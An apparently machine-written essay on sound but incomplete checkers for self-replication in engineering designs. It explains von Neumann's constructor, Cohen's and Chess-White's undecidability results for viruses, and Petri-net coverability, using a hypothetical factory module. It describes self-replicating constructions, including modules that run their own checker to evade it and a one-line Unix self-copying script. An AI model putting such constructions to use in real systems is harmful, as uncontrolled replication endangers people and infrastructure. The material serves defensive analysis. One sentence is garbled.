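# Conservative structural checks for self-replication in candidate designs

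## What a replicator needs and what a checker is asked to do

Self-replication is the process by which a machine, organism, molecule or program produces working copies of itself. Bacteria and computer worms do this, and engineers have drawn up plans for factories that would. Anyone who wants to automate design without creating self-replicators needs a way to check, before a design is built, whether it could replicate itself.

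Suppose a company uses an automated designer, a program that turns orders into complete engineering specifications, to find a cheap way to make pump housings at remote sites. The program submits a design for a factory module consisting of a steel container with a metal printer, a milling head, two robot arms, a controller, and a memory full of drawings. Most of the drawings show pump housings, but some show the module itself, because the arms are supposed to repair the printer when it wears out. The question is whether this module could make a second module, and whether the second could make a third.

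Real proposals come close to this. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a NASA study, describes a reprogrammable lunar factory that would build duplicates of itself, each able to replicate further. On a smaller scale, *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* describes assembler robots that move like inchworms over a lattice and can build more assemblers from ready-made modules.

A designer submits a specification, called a candidate design, and a procedure called a checker reads it and either clears it or flags it.

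### Why a limit on the machine is not enough

Capping a machine's mass and power is the obvious safeguard, but it limits the total only if the machine can't copy itself. Suppose each unit weighs one kilogram and draws ten watts, the most the rules allow, and can build another in a week, after which both carry on building. Starting with one unit, there are 2³⁰ units after 30 weeks, or about a billion. Together they weigh about a million tonnes and draw more than ten gigawatts, though each is within the cap. Slower copying only delays this, and at one copy a year, reaching the same number takes 30 years.

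If only the original can build, 30 weeks gives 31 units, compared with about a billion if every copy can build too. You can't tell from the first unit's mass or power which case applies. A billion units would need a million tonnes of material, so growth may stall early in practice. Vontiesenhausen's 1980 NASA memorandum, *Self-replicating systems*, covers both the mathematics of exponential growth and the problem of closure, which is roughly whether such a system can make all of its own parts.

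### Von Neumann's scheme

To build an object, a machine seems to need a full description of it, plus the equipment to read that description and act on it. This suggests that the machine must be more complicated than the object, so it isn't obvious that a machine can build its own equal. Moshe Sipper and James Reggia, in Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate*, compare the difficulty to an architect drawing a perfect blueprint of the architect's own studio. The blueprint hangs in the studio, so it must contain a small blueprint, which must contain a smaller one, and so on without end.

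The mathematician John von Neumann gave a solution in his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined large numbers of elementary parts, of about a dozen kinds, floating in a reservoir, and machines that assemble other machines from them. φ(X) denotes a description of machine X, which is itself a physical object, like a punched tape. The construction goes as follows.

1. A constructor, A, takes φ(X) and builds X from the floating parts.
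2. A copier, B, takes φ(X) and makes a second φ(X). It does not interpret the tape, any more than a photocopier reads a page.
3. A controller, C, sets A to build X, then sets B to copy φ(X), inserts the copy into the new X and releases the pair.
4. Call the combination A + B + C by the single letter D. D consists of ordinary parts, so it has a description, φ(D). Insert φ(D) into D and start it.

Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, writes the same thing as short equations, with the arrow standing for construction:

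A + φ(X) → X

B + φ(X) → φ(X)

A + B + C + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

Substituting D for X in the last line gives D + φ(D) → D + φ(D). The left side is the parent and the right side is the offspring. The parent remains afterwards. In Taylor's account, the controller runs the copier before the constructor. The order doesn't affect the result, so a checker that looked only for "build, then copy" would miss machines that copy first.

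The regress disappears because A follows the tape as instructions and B duplicates it as an object. In the studio, the blueprint includes a plan for a photocopier. The crew builds the new studio, including the photocopier, then copies the blueprint and hangs the copy there. Von Neumann pointed out that the argument is not circular either, because D is complete before anyone writes φ(D), and adding the tape doesn't change D.

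A alone does not multiply. Given φ(A), it builds a second A, but that A has no tape and so builds nothing. With the longer tape φ(A + φ(A)), the first A builds an A that carries the tape φ(A). This second A can build a third, but the third has no tape. Each lengthening of the tape adds only one more generation. B alone, given φ(B), makes copies of φ(B) but never another B.

Both statements assume that the environment contains only the reservoir. If A and φ(A) are instead in a workshop where an automatic copier duplicates every tape and loads the duplicates into any empty slot, A multiplies without any change to its parts.

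Von Neumann added a variation that matters for the factory module. If φ(D) is replaced with φ(D + F), where F is any other machine, the result reproduces itself and also makes F. A steady output of pump housings therefore doesn't show whether the module can replicate itself. Cells work like this too. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) match A to the ribosomes and their supporting machinery, B to the polymerase enzymes that copy DNA, C to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the tape to the DNA, though they note that the match is incomplete.

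Von Neumann's A can build anything that its parts and description language allow, which makes D a universal constructor. Universal construction is enough for replication, but replication requires far less. The standard counterexample is Christopher Langton's loop of 1984, which runs in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by one local rule. The loop has 86 cells, copies itself and does nothing else. Sipper's *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* gives estimates of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for von Neumann's machine in such a grid. Showing that a design is not a universal constructor therefore does not show whether it replicates, so a clearance has to rest on the absence of something that every replicator needs.

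*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives a clean example of such a clearance. It describes a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which small computing heads mark each cell they leave with an arrow. A head halts when it enters a cell marked by another head. A single head can still carry out any computation, but heads cannot pass information to one another, and the paper proves that no pattern in the automaton can proliferate indefinitely. The absence of one requirement, the transfer of information, clears every pattern at once. The automaton was designed for this purpose, and factory modules will be harder to clear, but the result does show that computing power is the wrong thing to test for.

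### What counts as a replicator

For a safety check, a replicator is a design whose working copies can increase in number without limit in the stated surroundings, no matter who or what does the copying.

A working copy can do what the original did, including make copies. For example, a child lattice robot must be free to move after assembly, so one that is stuck to the floor is not a working copy. The way the magnetic connections hold prevents its parent from building it flat on the lattice and then lifting it into position.

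The definition of a replicator should include its surroundings because replication depends on them. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) gives the example of snowshoe hares, which replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and even worse in deep space. It also mentions a Lego robot that replicates when parts lie in the right places along a track and hardly at all anywhere else. A checker can therefore clear a machine only for a particular environment, and the clearance no longer applies if someone moves the machine to a different one.

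Self-replication depends on whether the number of robots of a type increases, which can happen even if no robot builds another of its own type. The 2009 paper gives an example with three robot types. Type A can build type B and can convert a B into a C. Type B can do nothing. Type C builds nothing but can convert a B into an A. A single A builds two Bs and converts one of them into a C, which then converts the other B into an A. There are now two As, although no robot built one of its own type. A careless checker that examined each design separately and looked only for "builds itself" would clear all three.

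"Without limit" is an idealisation, since every real environment eventually runs out of something. The sensible reading is that the supplies in the stated surroundings count as inexhaustible, like the parts in von Neumann's reservoir, and that nothing else limits the number of copies. Cotler and colleagues describe a similar idea formally for cellular automata, using a bounded pattern that lasts at least two time steps and proliferates into arbitrarily many copies, each with the same bounded behaviour.

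This definition separates unlimited growth from two kinds of limited growth, neither of which makes a machine a replicator. A machine may make one copy and stop, for instance because the copy lacks a tape. Or it may make N copies, because each uses a sealed part from a stock of N that nothing can refill, so the total never exceeds N + 1 machines. Finite growth still needs its own numerical cap, because it can be very large. Suppose every unit carries a counter that drops by one at each generation and blocks copying at zero. If the counter starts at 30, the design can produce about a billion machines and still not meet the definition of a replicator. A counter stored in the copied description is also only as reliable as the copying, because one error or edit could remove it.

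Seeing replication stop is even weaker evidence of a limit. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes clusters of frog cells that can gather loose cells into new clusters that look and move as they do. The Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* reports that an AI-designed parent shape greatly extended the number of generations, as far as great-great-grandchildren. If changing the shape can add generations, the earlier stopping point was not a fixed limit for such clusters.

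### Why copies made by the surroundings count

Theorists of life have mostly wanted to exclude trivial cases of self-replication. Red dye spreading through water makes more red water, but it isn't considered an organism. Scientific American gives the example of a grid with one rule, under which an empty cell with exactly one "+" neighbour becomes a "+". A single "+" therefore produces four more, and the pattern keeps spreading, but the surroundings do all the copying. People have raised the same objection to counting biological viruses as self-replicating, and to counting programs that simply call the operating system's copy routine. One school calls a system "self-replicating" only if no outside agent controls its copying, even partly. Von Neumann instead wanted heritable mutation as a criterion, partly to exclude growing crystals.

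These filters are reasonable for a theory of life, but a safety check should use none of them. The result is a billion units whether they copied themselves or the operating system copied them. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* deliberately ignores control and considers only whether the presence of a system now leads to more of it later, which is close to what a checker needs. A check that required mutation would miss some replicators, since Freitas and Merkle argue that a machine can replicate without being able to evolve, and they recommend that combination as the safer way to build replicators.

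A checker could miss a replicator in Tierra, an artificial world in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. According to Taylor's analysis, a Tierran program carries the copier in its own code, but the constructor and the controller are largely in Tierra's operating system. A checker that searched the program's text for all three would find only the copier and wrongly conclude that the program can't replicate.

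A definition of a replicator can be too broad. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Richard Dawkins's definition takes in "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which would include a standard bolt. The safety definition is narrower because it counts only the services that the stated surroundings reliably provide. A server that duplicates any file it receives is such a service, but a bolt factory that waits for a person to place each order is not. DNA also depends on its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* remarks that nobody thinks a strand on a glass slide would start replicating by itself, since it needs highly complicated molecular machinery. A checker should therefore pass the strand if the stated surroundings are a slide, and fail it if they are a cell.

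### The checker's job

A checker gives one of two answers about a design that either is or is not a replicator, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The design is a replicator | The design is not a replicator |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker clears it** | False negative | Correct clearance |
| **The checker flags it** | Correct flag | False positive |

A checker is sound if it produces no false negatives, meaning it never clears a design that can self-replicate, provided its model of the design and the surroundings is right. It is incomplete if it produces false positives, meaning it flags some designs that cannot. No algorithm can classify every design correctly, so any checker will sometimes make an error or refuse to clear a design. It is sensible to let these cases be false positives, because resolving one takes a redesign or an afternoon of an engineer's time, while after a false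 negative it may be too late to recall the units by the time anyone counts them. A flag therefore means only that the checker could not show the design to be safe.

A sound checker is easy to build, since one that flags every design never clears a replicator. It is harder to clear a useful share of harmless designs without letting a replicator through. It is also easy to forget that soundness depends on the model of the surroundings. If the model leaves out a warehouse full of spare motors, a checker with flawless logic can still clear a replicator.

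The checks look for four features, and a design passes if the checker can show that any one of them is missing:

- Access to a self-description: the design, or whatever copies it, can get at enough information to rebuild it, either from a stored blueprint, genome or source code or by self-inspection, which means examining its own body or code.
- Copying machinery: some parts or services, inside the design or around it, turn a description or an original into a second working instance.
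- A resource-acquisition pathway: some chain of steps brings in matter, energy, computing power or permissions for further copies without a fresh human grant.
- Production closure: the processes involved make, between them, everything they consume, apart from freely available inputs.

The self-description is the least straightforward of these, because researchers have evolved replicators with no identifiable description. "Access" therefore has to cover much more than a file of drawings.

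The factory module stores its own drawings in memory, so it cannbe cleared for lacking a description of itself, and its two-armed printer looks a lot like copying machinery. The best chance of clearing it is that nothing in the container can make a microchip for the controller, and a second module would not work without one. Whether that is enough depends on whether the site has a parts account that automatically orders controllers.

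## Why no checker can decide replication exactly

The proof that no algorithm can correctly sort every design into replicators and non-replicators comes from early work on computer viruses. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. He then proved, in only a few lines, that no procedure can read a program and always tell correctly whether it is a virus.

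### A program that consults its own checker

Suppose there is such a procedure, D. It accepts the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". D is itself a program, so other programs can include it as a subroutine. Cohen's example, which he named contradictory-virus (CV for short), does the following:

1. Run D on the text of CV.
2. If the answer is "not a virus", infect another program.
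3. If the answer is "virus", infect nothing and carry on.

If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program, so it is one. D is wrong about CV either way, so no such D exists.

The same argument works for the factory module. Suppose its controller holds the checker's software as well as the module's drawings. On start-up, the module runs the checker on its own complete specification. It builds a second module if the checker clears it, and otherwise makes pump housings. A checker that clears this module has let a replicator through, so a sound checker has to flag it. The flagged module only makes pump housings, so the checker has rejected a harmless design. Cohen's argument therefore shows how to construct, for any sound checker, a harmless design that the checker flags.

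CV needs its own text, which seems to raise the problem of the blueprint that contains itself. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem solves this problem. The computer scientist Jean-Yves Marion explains that Kleene's proof is constructive. Like a compiler, it turns a specification that refers to "this program" into a program that meets the specification. In practice, a program can often read its own file.

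Cohen's proof has a small gap. Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, credit Franz Steinparz with noticing that D might itself be a virus. CV would then spread an infection by running D, so the answer "virus" would be correct. The proof doesn't exclude such a checker, although nobody would want one that replicates whenever someone runs it. Cohen closed the gap in 1989 with a second proof, based on the halting problem.

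### The halting problem

Banning designs that contain their own checker would not make an exact checker possible. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a designer could disguise the checker, and Cohen also proved that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it correctly in every case. In the usual short proof, we assume that a machine M can do so and use it to build another machine, M\*. M\* reads a program's text and uses M to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. M\* then loops forever if the program halts, and halts if it doesn't. Given its own text, M\* halts exactly when it doesn't halt, so M cannot exist.

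Now suppose someone has an exact checker for replication. For any program p and input i, they can write down the following design:

1. Simulate p running on i, inside a sealed part of the controller's memory where p cannot operate any machinery.
2. If the simulation finishes, build a complete copy of this design, including p and i, and start it. Then keep building more.

If p halts on i, the design copies itself after some delay, each copy does the same, and the number of copies grows without limit. If p never halts, the design never makes anything. The exact checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The design doesn't contain or refer to a checker.

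Suppose p searches for an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. A module that replicates once p finds one is a replicator if such a number exists and harmless if none does. Mathematicians have worked on that question for centuries without settling it, and an exact checker would have to settle it before approving a factory that contains the module.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves out

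The same construction works for many properties besides replication. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

Suppose programs that never halt lack some property, and let q be a program that has it. Given any program p and input i, we can write a new program that runs p on i and then behaves like q. If p halts on i, the new program computes the same function as q and so has the property. If p doesn't halt on i, the new program never halts either, so it lacks the property. A checker that could decide the property could therefore decide whether p halts on i. If programs that never halt do have the property, the same argument works for its negation.

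Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to "prints its own text", though people often cite it as if it did. Suppose program P prints its own text, and Q is P with a comment added. Q still prints the text of P, so P and Q compute the same function, but only P prints itself. The property depends on the program's text as well as its function, so replication needs the separate argument above, in which the design's own text is part of what it copies.

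The theorem also doesn't cover facts that a checker can read directly from a specification. A checker can decide, for example, whether a program is longer than a thousand lines or whether a parts list includes a robot arm. The tests for missing features rely on such facts.

### Does replication cause the undecidability?

Sayama points out in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* that Cohen's proof would work with almost any behaviour in place of replication. But Sayama also thinks self-replication is what makes the behaviour of universal machines undecidable in the first place.

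Sayama's argument starts with a machine M′ that reads a program's text and works out whether the program halts when given that text as input. When M′ is given its own text, it has to work out what M′ does with the text of M′, which requires working out the same thing again, without end. If "work out the behaviour of" is replaced with "construct", this has the same form as von Neumann's D + φ(D) → D + φ(D). The simulated machines also pile up on the tape, each represented more indirectly than the last. Sayama notes that Turing's original proof used a similar circle. Turing avoided the trick of doing the opposite because he feared it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

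The resemblance doesn't show that replication causes undecidability. M′ gets caught in the circle only if it works by simulation. By assumption it always halts, so the correct answer about M′ on its own text is "halts", and a machine that just printed this answer would be right. To rule out every method, a proof needs a machine designed to go wrong, such as M\*. Turing's version uses the supposed decision procedure to list other machines and then copies out digits that they compute, until it reaches itself on the list and gets stuck.

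The cellular automaton of Cotler and colleagues is also evidence against Sayama's stronger claim. A single head in it can carry out any computation, so its halting problem is undecidable, but no pattern can proliferate indefinitely. Sayama could reply that the head can simulate itself simulating itself, but that reply stretches "self-replication" to cover nested simulations, which create no new machines.

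Sayama's comparison with quines, programs that print their own source code, is more useful for a checker. A quine prints inert text and stops, while von Neumann's machine builds another active machine, which then starts building too. A checker therefore has to follow what the products do, and if it does this by simulation alone, it will never finish when the design is a replicator.

### What a trial run can settle

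Some undecidable questions are harder than others, which affects what testing can achieve. Suppose an engineer can run a design, or a perfect simulation of it, for as long as they like, and can recognise a working copy when one appears.

| Question about the design | Can a run confirm it? | Can a run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make a copy within 30 days? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it ever make a copy? | Yes | Not in general |
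| Does it ever make more than 1,000 copies? | Yes | Not in general |
| Does it make more than N copies, for every N? | Not in general | Not in general |

If the module builds its first copy on day 40, the engineer knows that it can make one, but if it has built nothing by day 400, it might still build a copy on day 401. Sometimes the engineer can prove that it never will, for instance by showing that the controller has entered a loop, but no method finds such a proof in every case.

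The last row, which is the definition of a replicator, is harder still to decide. No trial run can show whether copying will continue forever, because it may stop after any number of copies or resume after any pause. Suppose a module searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Each time it finds a new pair, it builds one copy, which continues the search from that point. If there are infinitely many twin primes, the number of modules grows without limit. If there are only K pairs, copying stops with at most 2ᴷ modules.

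More generally, the module could run any program p instead of the search, on input 0, then 1, then 2, building a copy each time p finishes. The module is a replicator exactly when p halts on every input. This question belongs to a class logicians call Π₂, which consists of questions of the form "for every N, is there a time t such that…?", where any particular N and t can be checked by calculation. It is among the hardest in the class, and even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could not decide it for every p. The device could determine whether the number of modules ever passes a particular N, but there are infinitely many N to check.

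Adleman (1988), in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses*, found that the set of viruses is Π₂-complete, meaning that it belongs to this same level and is as hard as anything in it. His "for every" has a different origin, because he treated a virus as a procedure that turns any program into an infected one, so it has to finish on every program. His result concerns infection, not population growth, but the module that runs p shows that unlimited growth is at least as hard.

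Monitoring a design in use doesn't avoid the problem either. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, counts as a virus under his definition if it compiles a new version of itself, which it does only when given the right input. To predict whether an input will trigger copying, a monitor has to analyse the input, which is the original problem.

### A virus that defeats every exact detector

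No detector works for all viruses, but the results so far don't rule out a perfect detector for each one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, thought that any particular virus could be detected. One of his viruses marked infected files with 1234567 on the first line, and a checker could look for that number. He added that an attacker could defeat this checker by changing the mark to 123456.

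David Chess and Steve White showed in 2000 that some viruses have no error-free detector. In their construction, as summarised by Selçuk and colleagues, a virus W carries a subroutine that examines W's current text, and W spreads only if the subroutine returns "false". W can also replace this subroutine with a different one. For any proposed detector C, some version of W therefore has C as its subroutine. If C flags that version, it doesn't spread, so the flag is a false positive. If C doesn't flag it, it spreads and C has missed it.

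Chess and White then relaxed the standard. The detector must still return "true" for every program infected with W and "false" for every program with no virus, but it may return either answer for programs infected with some other virus. The same argument shows that no detector can meet this standard either.

Marion's conclusion from mutation that "viruses cannot be detected" is too strong, because the relaxed standard still forbids false positives on clean programs. A checker that may reject clean programs can catch every version of W that spreads by flagging everything with W's general form, including the versions that never spread. Cohen's claim therefore holds in a weaker sense, where false positives are allowed.

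### Why finite machines don't make exactness cheap

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real controller has. A closed, deterministic machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so after 2ⁿ steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat. In principle, a checker could run it for that long and know for certain whether it ever stops, but even one kilobyte of memory gives about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, far too many to run through.

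Limiting each machine's memory may not make replication decidable, because every copy adds its own memory. A growing population of small modules that pass messages can act as one computer with unlimited storage, as the cells of a cellular automaton do. Bounding the memory settles questions about one module in finite surroundings, but it doesn't settle whether the population grows without limit if supplies are treated as inexhaustible.

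Diomidis Spinellis examined how hard detection remains when the virus is known and its length is bounded. He used the satisfiability problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly. Such a method would also provide a quick way to solve every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check.

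His virus has three parts: a replication function f, a flag s, initially false, and a counter c, initially 0. Each generation uses the binary digits of c as trial values for the formula's variables. If those values satisfy the formula, it sets s to true; otherwise it leaves s unchanged. It then adds one to c, up to a maximum of 2ᴺ for N variables. For the formula (x₀ or x₁) and not x₀, the trials at c = 0 and c = 1 fail. At c = 2, x₁ is true and x₀ is false, so s becomes true, and after four generations the virus is (f, true, 4). In general, the original virus can turn into (f, true, 2ᴺ) only if the formula is satisfiable. A fast detector that could always recognise this virus's descendants could therefore be used to solve satisfiability fast.

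Spinellis concludes that identifying bounded-length mutating viruses is NP-complete. His argument shows that the problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, which is the part that matters here. NP-completeness also requires a short, checkable proof for every "yes" answer. In his example, a satisfying assignment is such a proof, but he doesn't show that every bounded-length virus has one.

Identifying a known virus's descendants also differs from detecting replication. Every program in Spinellis's family replicates, whether or not its formula is satisfiable, so a replication checker could flag the whole family. Spinellis describes a detector that does this in time proportional to the program's length. He calls the extra detections false positives because those programs are not true descendants of the original virus, but a replication checker would be correct to flag them.

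A factory module could be designed to search for values that satisfy a formula and replicate only if it finds some. A checker could then predict replication only by determining whether such values exist. With 100 true-or-false variables, the module's specification would still fit on a few pages, but there would be about 10³⁰ assignments. A computer trying a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them. Many formulas have shortcuts, but no known shortcut works for all of them.

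### What the theorems leave open

All these results concern checkers that must be right about every design. They don't rule out a sound one-sided check, which flags every design that can replicate but also flags some that can't. At the extreme, a checker that flags everything is sound but useless, because it approves no designs.

No sound checker is the best possible. Given any sound checker C, we can build Cohen's contradictory module around it. C has to flag the module, which therefore never replicates. A second checker that clears this module and otherwise agrees with C is still sound, and it clears one more harmless design. Adding odd cases one at a time would be a poor way to improve a checker, but it shows that the theorems set no limit on the share of ordinary designs that a sound checker can clear.

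Results from malware tools are encouraging, though their errors call for some caution. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool by Mihai Christodorescu and others that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour and returns "yes" or "don't know". It caught all seven variants of the Netsky email worm and all seven of Bagle, but missed the Sober worm because the prototype couldn't follow calls into one of Microsoft's software libraries. On a harmless sample, it classed 97.78% of programs as benign and couldn't disassemble the other 2.22%. A replication checker would have to treat "don't know" as a possible replicator. It would need to flag any program that it couldn't disassemble or whose library calls it couldn't follow, and the harmless ones among them would add to its false positives.

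Restricting what designers can write also helps. In Cohen's simplest example, a computer system can only display a file, so no infection can occur. A checker can also decide replication exactly for some richer design languages. A third option is to check a weaker claim, such as "no more than 50 copies within a year". A checker can settle this for a fully specified, finite system, although the calculation may be enormous and the result covers only that year.

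Cohen warned that protection based on cautious estimates tends to make a system less and less usable, because restrictions build up as information passes between users until nobody can share anything. A design checker can start afresh with each submission, but every machine it clears may become part of the surroundings for the next one. A module that was safe because nothing at the site could make its controller may need a new check once the site gets a chip plant. A sound checker is therefore worth having only if it keeps clearing a useful share of harmless designs as the site adds machines.

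## Describing the design and its surroundings

Whether a candidate design is a replicator depends on its surroundings, so a checker starts with a written description of the design and of the place where it will run. The description of the place, called the environment model, lists the parts, services and inputs that the surroundings supply.

### Any string is a virus somewhere

In 1989, Cohen proved that whether a program is a virus depends on the machine that runs it. He treated a program as a string of symbols on the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Roughly, a string is a virus for a machine if reading it always leads the machine to write the same string, or an evolved form of it, elsewhere on the tape. Spinellis reports that Cohen showed any finite string is a virus for some machine. For some machines every string is a virus, and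 for others none is.

The string 0110 contains no instructions, but it is a virus for a machine whose rules compare the tape with 0110 and, on finding a match, write 0110 again further along. Van Zelst (2008), in *Modeling Computer Viruses*, objects that such a proof only restates the fact that a machine can recognise any finite set of strings, and that it has nothing to do with real viruses. The objection is fair for viruses, since nobody builds computers this way, but people do build stockrooms this way. If scanning a part's barcode automatically triggers an order for another, the site duplicates the part because of a number printed on it, and studying the part itself would not reveal this.

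Van Zelst also shows that whether something replicates can depend on how its surroundings produce their results. He describes two machines that both add a 1 to the end of their input. One writes the 1 directly, while the other writes a 0 and then changes it to a 1. Their results always agree, but the string "0" is a virus only for the second machine, because that machine briefly writes an extra 0. Similarly, a repair service could mend a printer by changing its nozzle, or build a new printer and scrap the old one. The customer gets a working printer either way, but rebuilding leaves two printers on site for a while, and a robot arm might reach the old one before it is scrapped. The environment model therefore has to describe how each service works as well as what it delivers.

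### What a submission must contain

Webster (2004), in *ASM-based Modelling of Self-Replicating Programs*, noted that anyone who models a computer virus also implicitly models the environment it needs. A submission should describe that environment explicitly. For the factory module, the description would include the following.

| What to list | For the factory module | Easy to forget |
|---|---|---|
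| Parts | Container, printer, milling head, arms, controller, drawings | Spares packed in the container |
| Operations | Print, mill, lift, fit parts together | Unintended uses, such as an arm unbolting its own printer |
| Inputs | Steel powder, electricity, orders | Scrap from other machines |
| Services | Parts account, network, repair crew | Anything that happens automatically |
| What it may create | Housings, replacement parts, new drawings | Files that another machine will run |

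Each operation also needs a note of what must be present for it to happen. *R-Models* (Webster and Malcolm, 2012) gives a format for this: a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and the things each action requires. One example is a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. It attaches to a cell and inserts its genome, then new virus parts form, mature and leave the cell. Attachment requires both the virus and the cell, while the other four actions require only the cell, so a list of what the virus does for itself would include only one of the five actions.

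The line between a design and its surroundings is partly a matter of choice. Webster and Malcolm prove that for every model in which something replicates without help, there is another model of the same system in which it has help, and vice versa. For example, von Neumann's machine replicates unaided if we treat the grid's update rule as given, but we could equally say that the rule makes the copies. This is another reason to count copies no matter who or what makes them.

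The list of what a design may create is the hardest to complete, because harmless-looking products can become active later. Marion points out that a universal Turing machine runs a program by reading it as data, so whether a file is a program depends on what reads it. Spinellis describes how this can happen by accident in a buffer overflow, where input too long for its allotted space overwrites part of a carelessly written program's memory and the program then runs some of the input as code. Even a picture or a song can carry a virus this way. Knowing that a module only writes drawings therefore doesn't rule out self-replication if any printer on the site will build whatever drawing it receives.

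The submission also needs a test for what counts as a working copy. Cohen's formal definition lets a virus evolve into something much simpler. Van Zelst shows that if a machine always makes its input more than two symbols longer and never returns to its starting state, every string up to any chosen length is a virus for it under Cohen's definition. This is because a single new symbol can count as the evolved copy. A checker with an equally loose test might count a printed bolt as a working copy of the module.

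### A program in its system context

The usual Turing machine is a poor model of a design's surroundings. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns argue in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection* that one can't treat a real computer exposed to viruses as simply a finite Turing machine. Van Zelst's reason is that a universal Turing machine runs one program and stops, so the tape holds no other program to infect.

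Jacob, Filiol and Debar (2009), in *Formalization of malware through process calculi*, start with the surroundings instead. They use the join-calculus, a notation for programs that run at the same time and send messages over named channels. Each rule waits for certain messages and acts once they have all arrived. They model a computer as a "system context", a set of these rules with a gap for the program under test.

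The context contains services and resources. A service takes a request and returns a result. A resource stores something, and other programs can read it, write to it, and run it if it is a program file. Three services matter most for replication. One starts a program, one identifies the program that is currently running, and one copies data. Jacob and colleagues match these to functions in real operating systems, such as CreateProcess, GetModuleFileName and CopyFile in Windows.

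A program replicates in this model when it sends its own definition to a resource. Jacob and colleagues also require the copy to make a further copy when run. They divide viruses into four classes according to what supplies the self-reference, meaning access to the program's own text, and what supplies the copying mechanism. The classes follow *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, in which Webster and Malcolm sorted replicators of all kinds in the same way. Their examples appear in the table.

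| | Copying mechanism inside | Copying mechanism supplied by the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-reference inside** | Class I: von Neumann's machine with its tape | Class II: the T4 bacteriophage |
| **Self-reference supplied by the system** | Class III: a compiler, given its own source code | Class IV: a page in a photocopier |

All four replicate if the system provides the right services and somewhere to put the copies. Jacob and colleagues prove this in detail for Class III. We call the virus v and assume the system has several program files.

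1. The system's start service runs v and records it as the current program.
2. v calls the service that identifies the current program, and the service returns v.
3. v's own search routine picks file 1 as the target.
4. v's own copying routine writes v into file 1.
5. Later, something runs file 1. The start service records v as the current program again, and the same steps write v into file 2.

The other classes need only small changes, and the result is the same for each. In Classes I and II, a routine inside v supplies its text at step 2. In Classes II and IV, the system's copier does the writing at step 4.

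Webster and Malcolm's later paper includes a one-line Class IV program for Unix: `cp $0 $0.copy`. The command `cp` copies a file, and `$0` stands for the name used to start the script. The program contains neither a copier nor a stored description, but if the system runs every script in the folder each night, there will be one more copy each morning. A checker that inspected only the program, and cleared it if either feature was missing, would flag Class I and clear the other three classes.

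Jacob and colleagues treat the search for a target as part of the virus in all four classes, because they knew of no malware that left the search entirely to the system. At a physical site, however, scheduling software may decide where the next machine goes, so the environment model should also list choosing a location as a service.

### Fixed names and Petri nets

In the full join-calculus, no algorithm can always tell whether a program replicates in a given context, as we would expect from Cohen's contradictory virus. However, Jacob and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists if neither the program nor its context can create new names. Each name identifies a channel, and every new file needs new names. A program that can keep creating channels can link them into a memory of any length, so deciding whether it replicates can require solving the halting problem.

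If the names are fixed, the possible messages are fixed too. With 40 channels and 60 possible values per message, there are at most 2,400 combinations. The state of the system is then the number of messages of each kind that are waiting. Jacob and colleagues use this to translate the problem, through two simpler notations, into a question about Petri nets.

A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A transition can occur whenever the tokens it removes are available. Here is a small net for the factory module, in which each token stands for one item:

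- Deliver steel: nothing → 1 steel
- Build frame: 1 module + 5 steel → 1 module + 1 frame
- Assemble: 1 module + 1 frame + 1 controller → 2 modules

The module appears on both sides of "build frame" because the work occupies it without using it up.

Coverability is the question of whether a net can reach a state with at least a given number of tokens in chosen places. Suppose the site starts with one module and no controllers. To find out whether there can ever be two modules, we work backwards. Only "assemble" adds a module, and it needs a module, a frame and a controller. The module can make the frame from steel, and deliveries provide the steel, so an earlier state with one module and one controller would be enough. But no transition makes a controller, and the site starts without one, so there can never be two modules and the checker clears the design.

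A general algorithm does the same thing for any Petri net. It works backwards from the target, collecting the smallest states that can reach it, until it finds no new ones, which always happens eventually. In the translation from the join-calculus, the target is a single token in a place that stands for "the program has sent its own definition to a resource". If the net can't cover that target, the program never makes a copy of itself.

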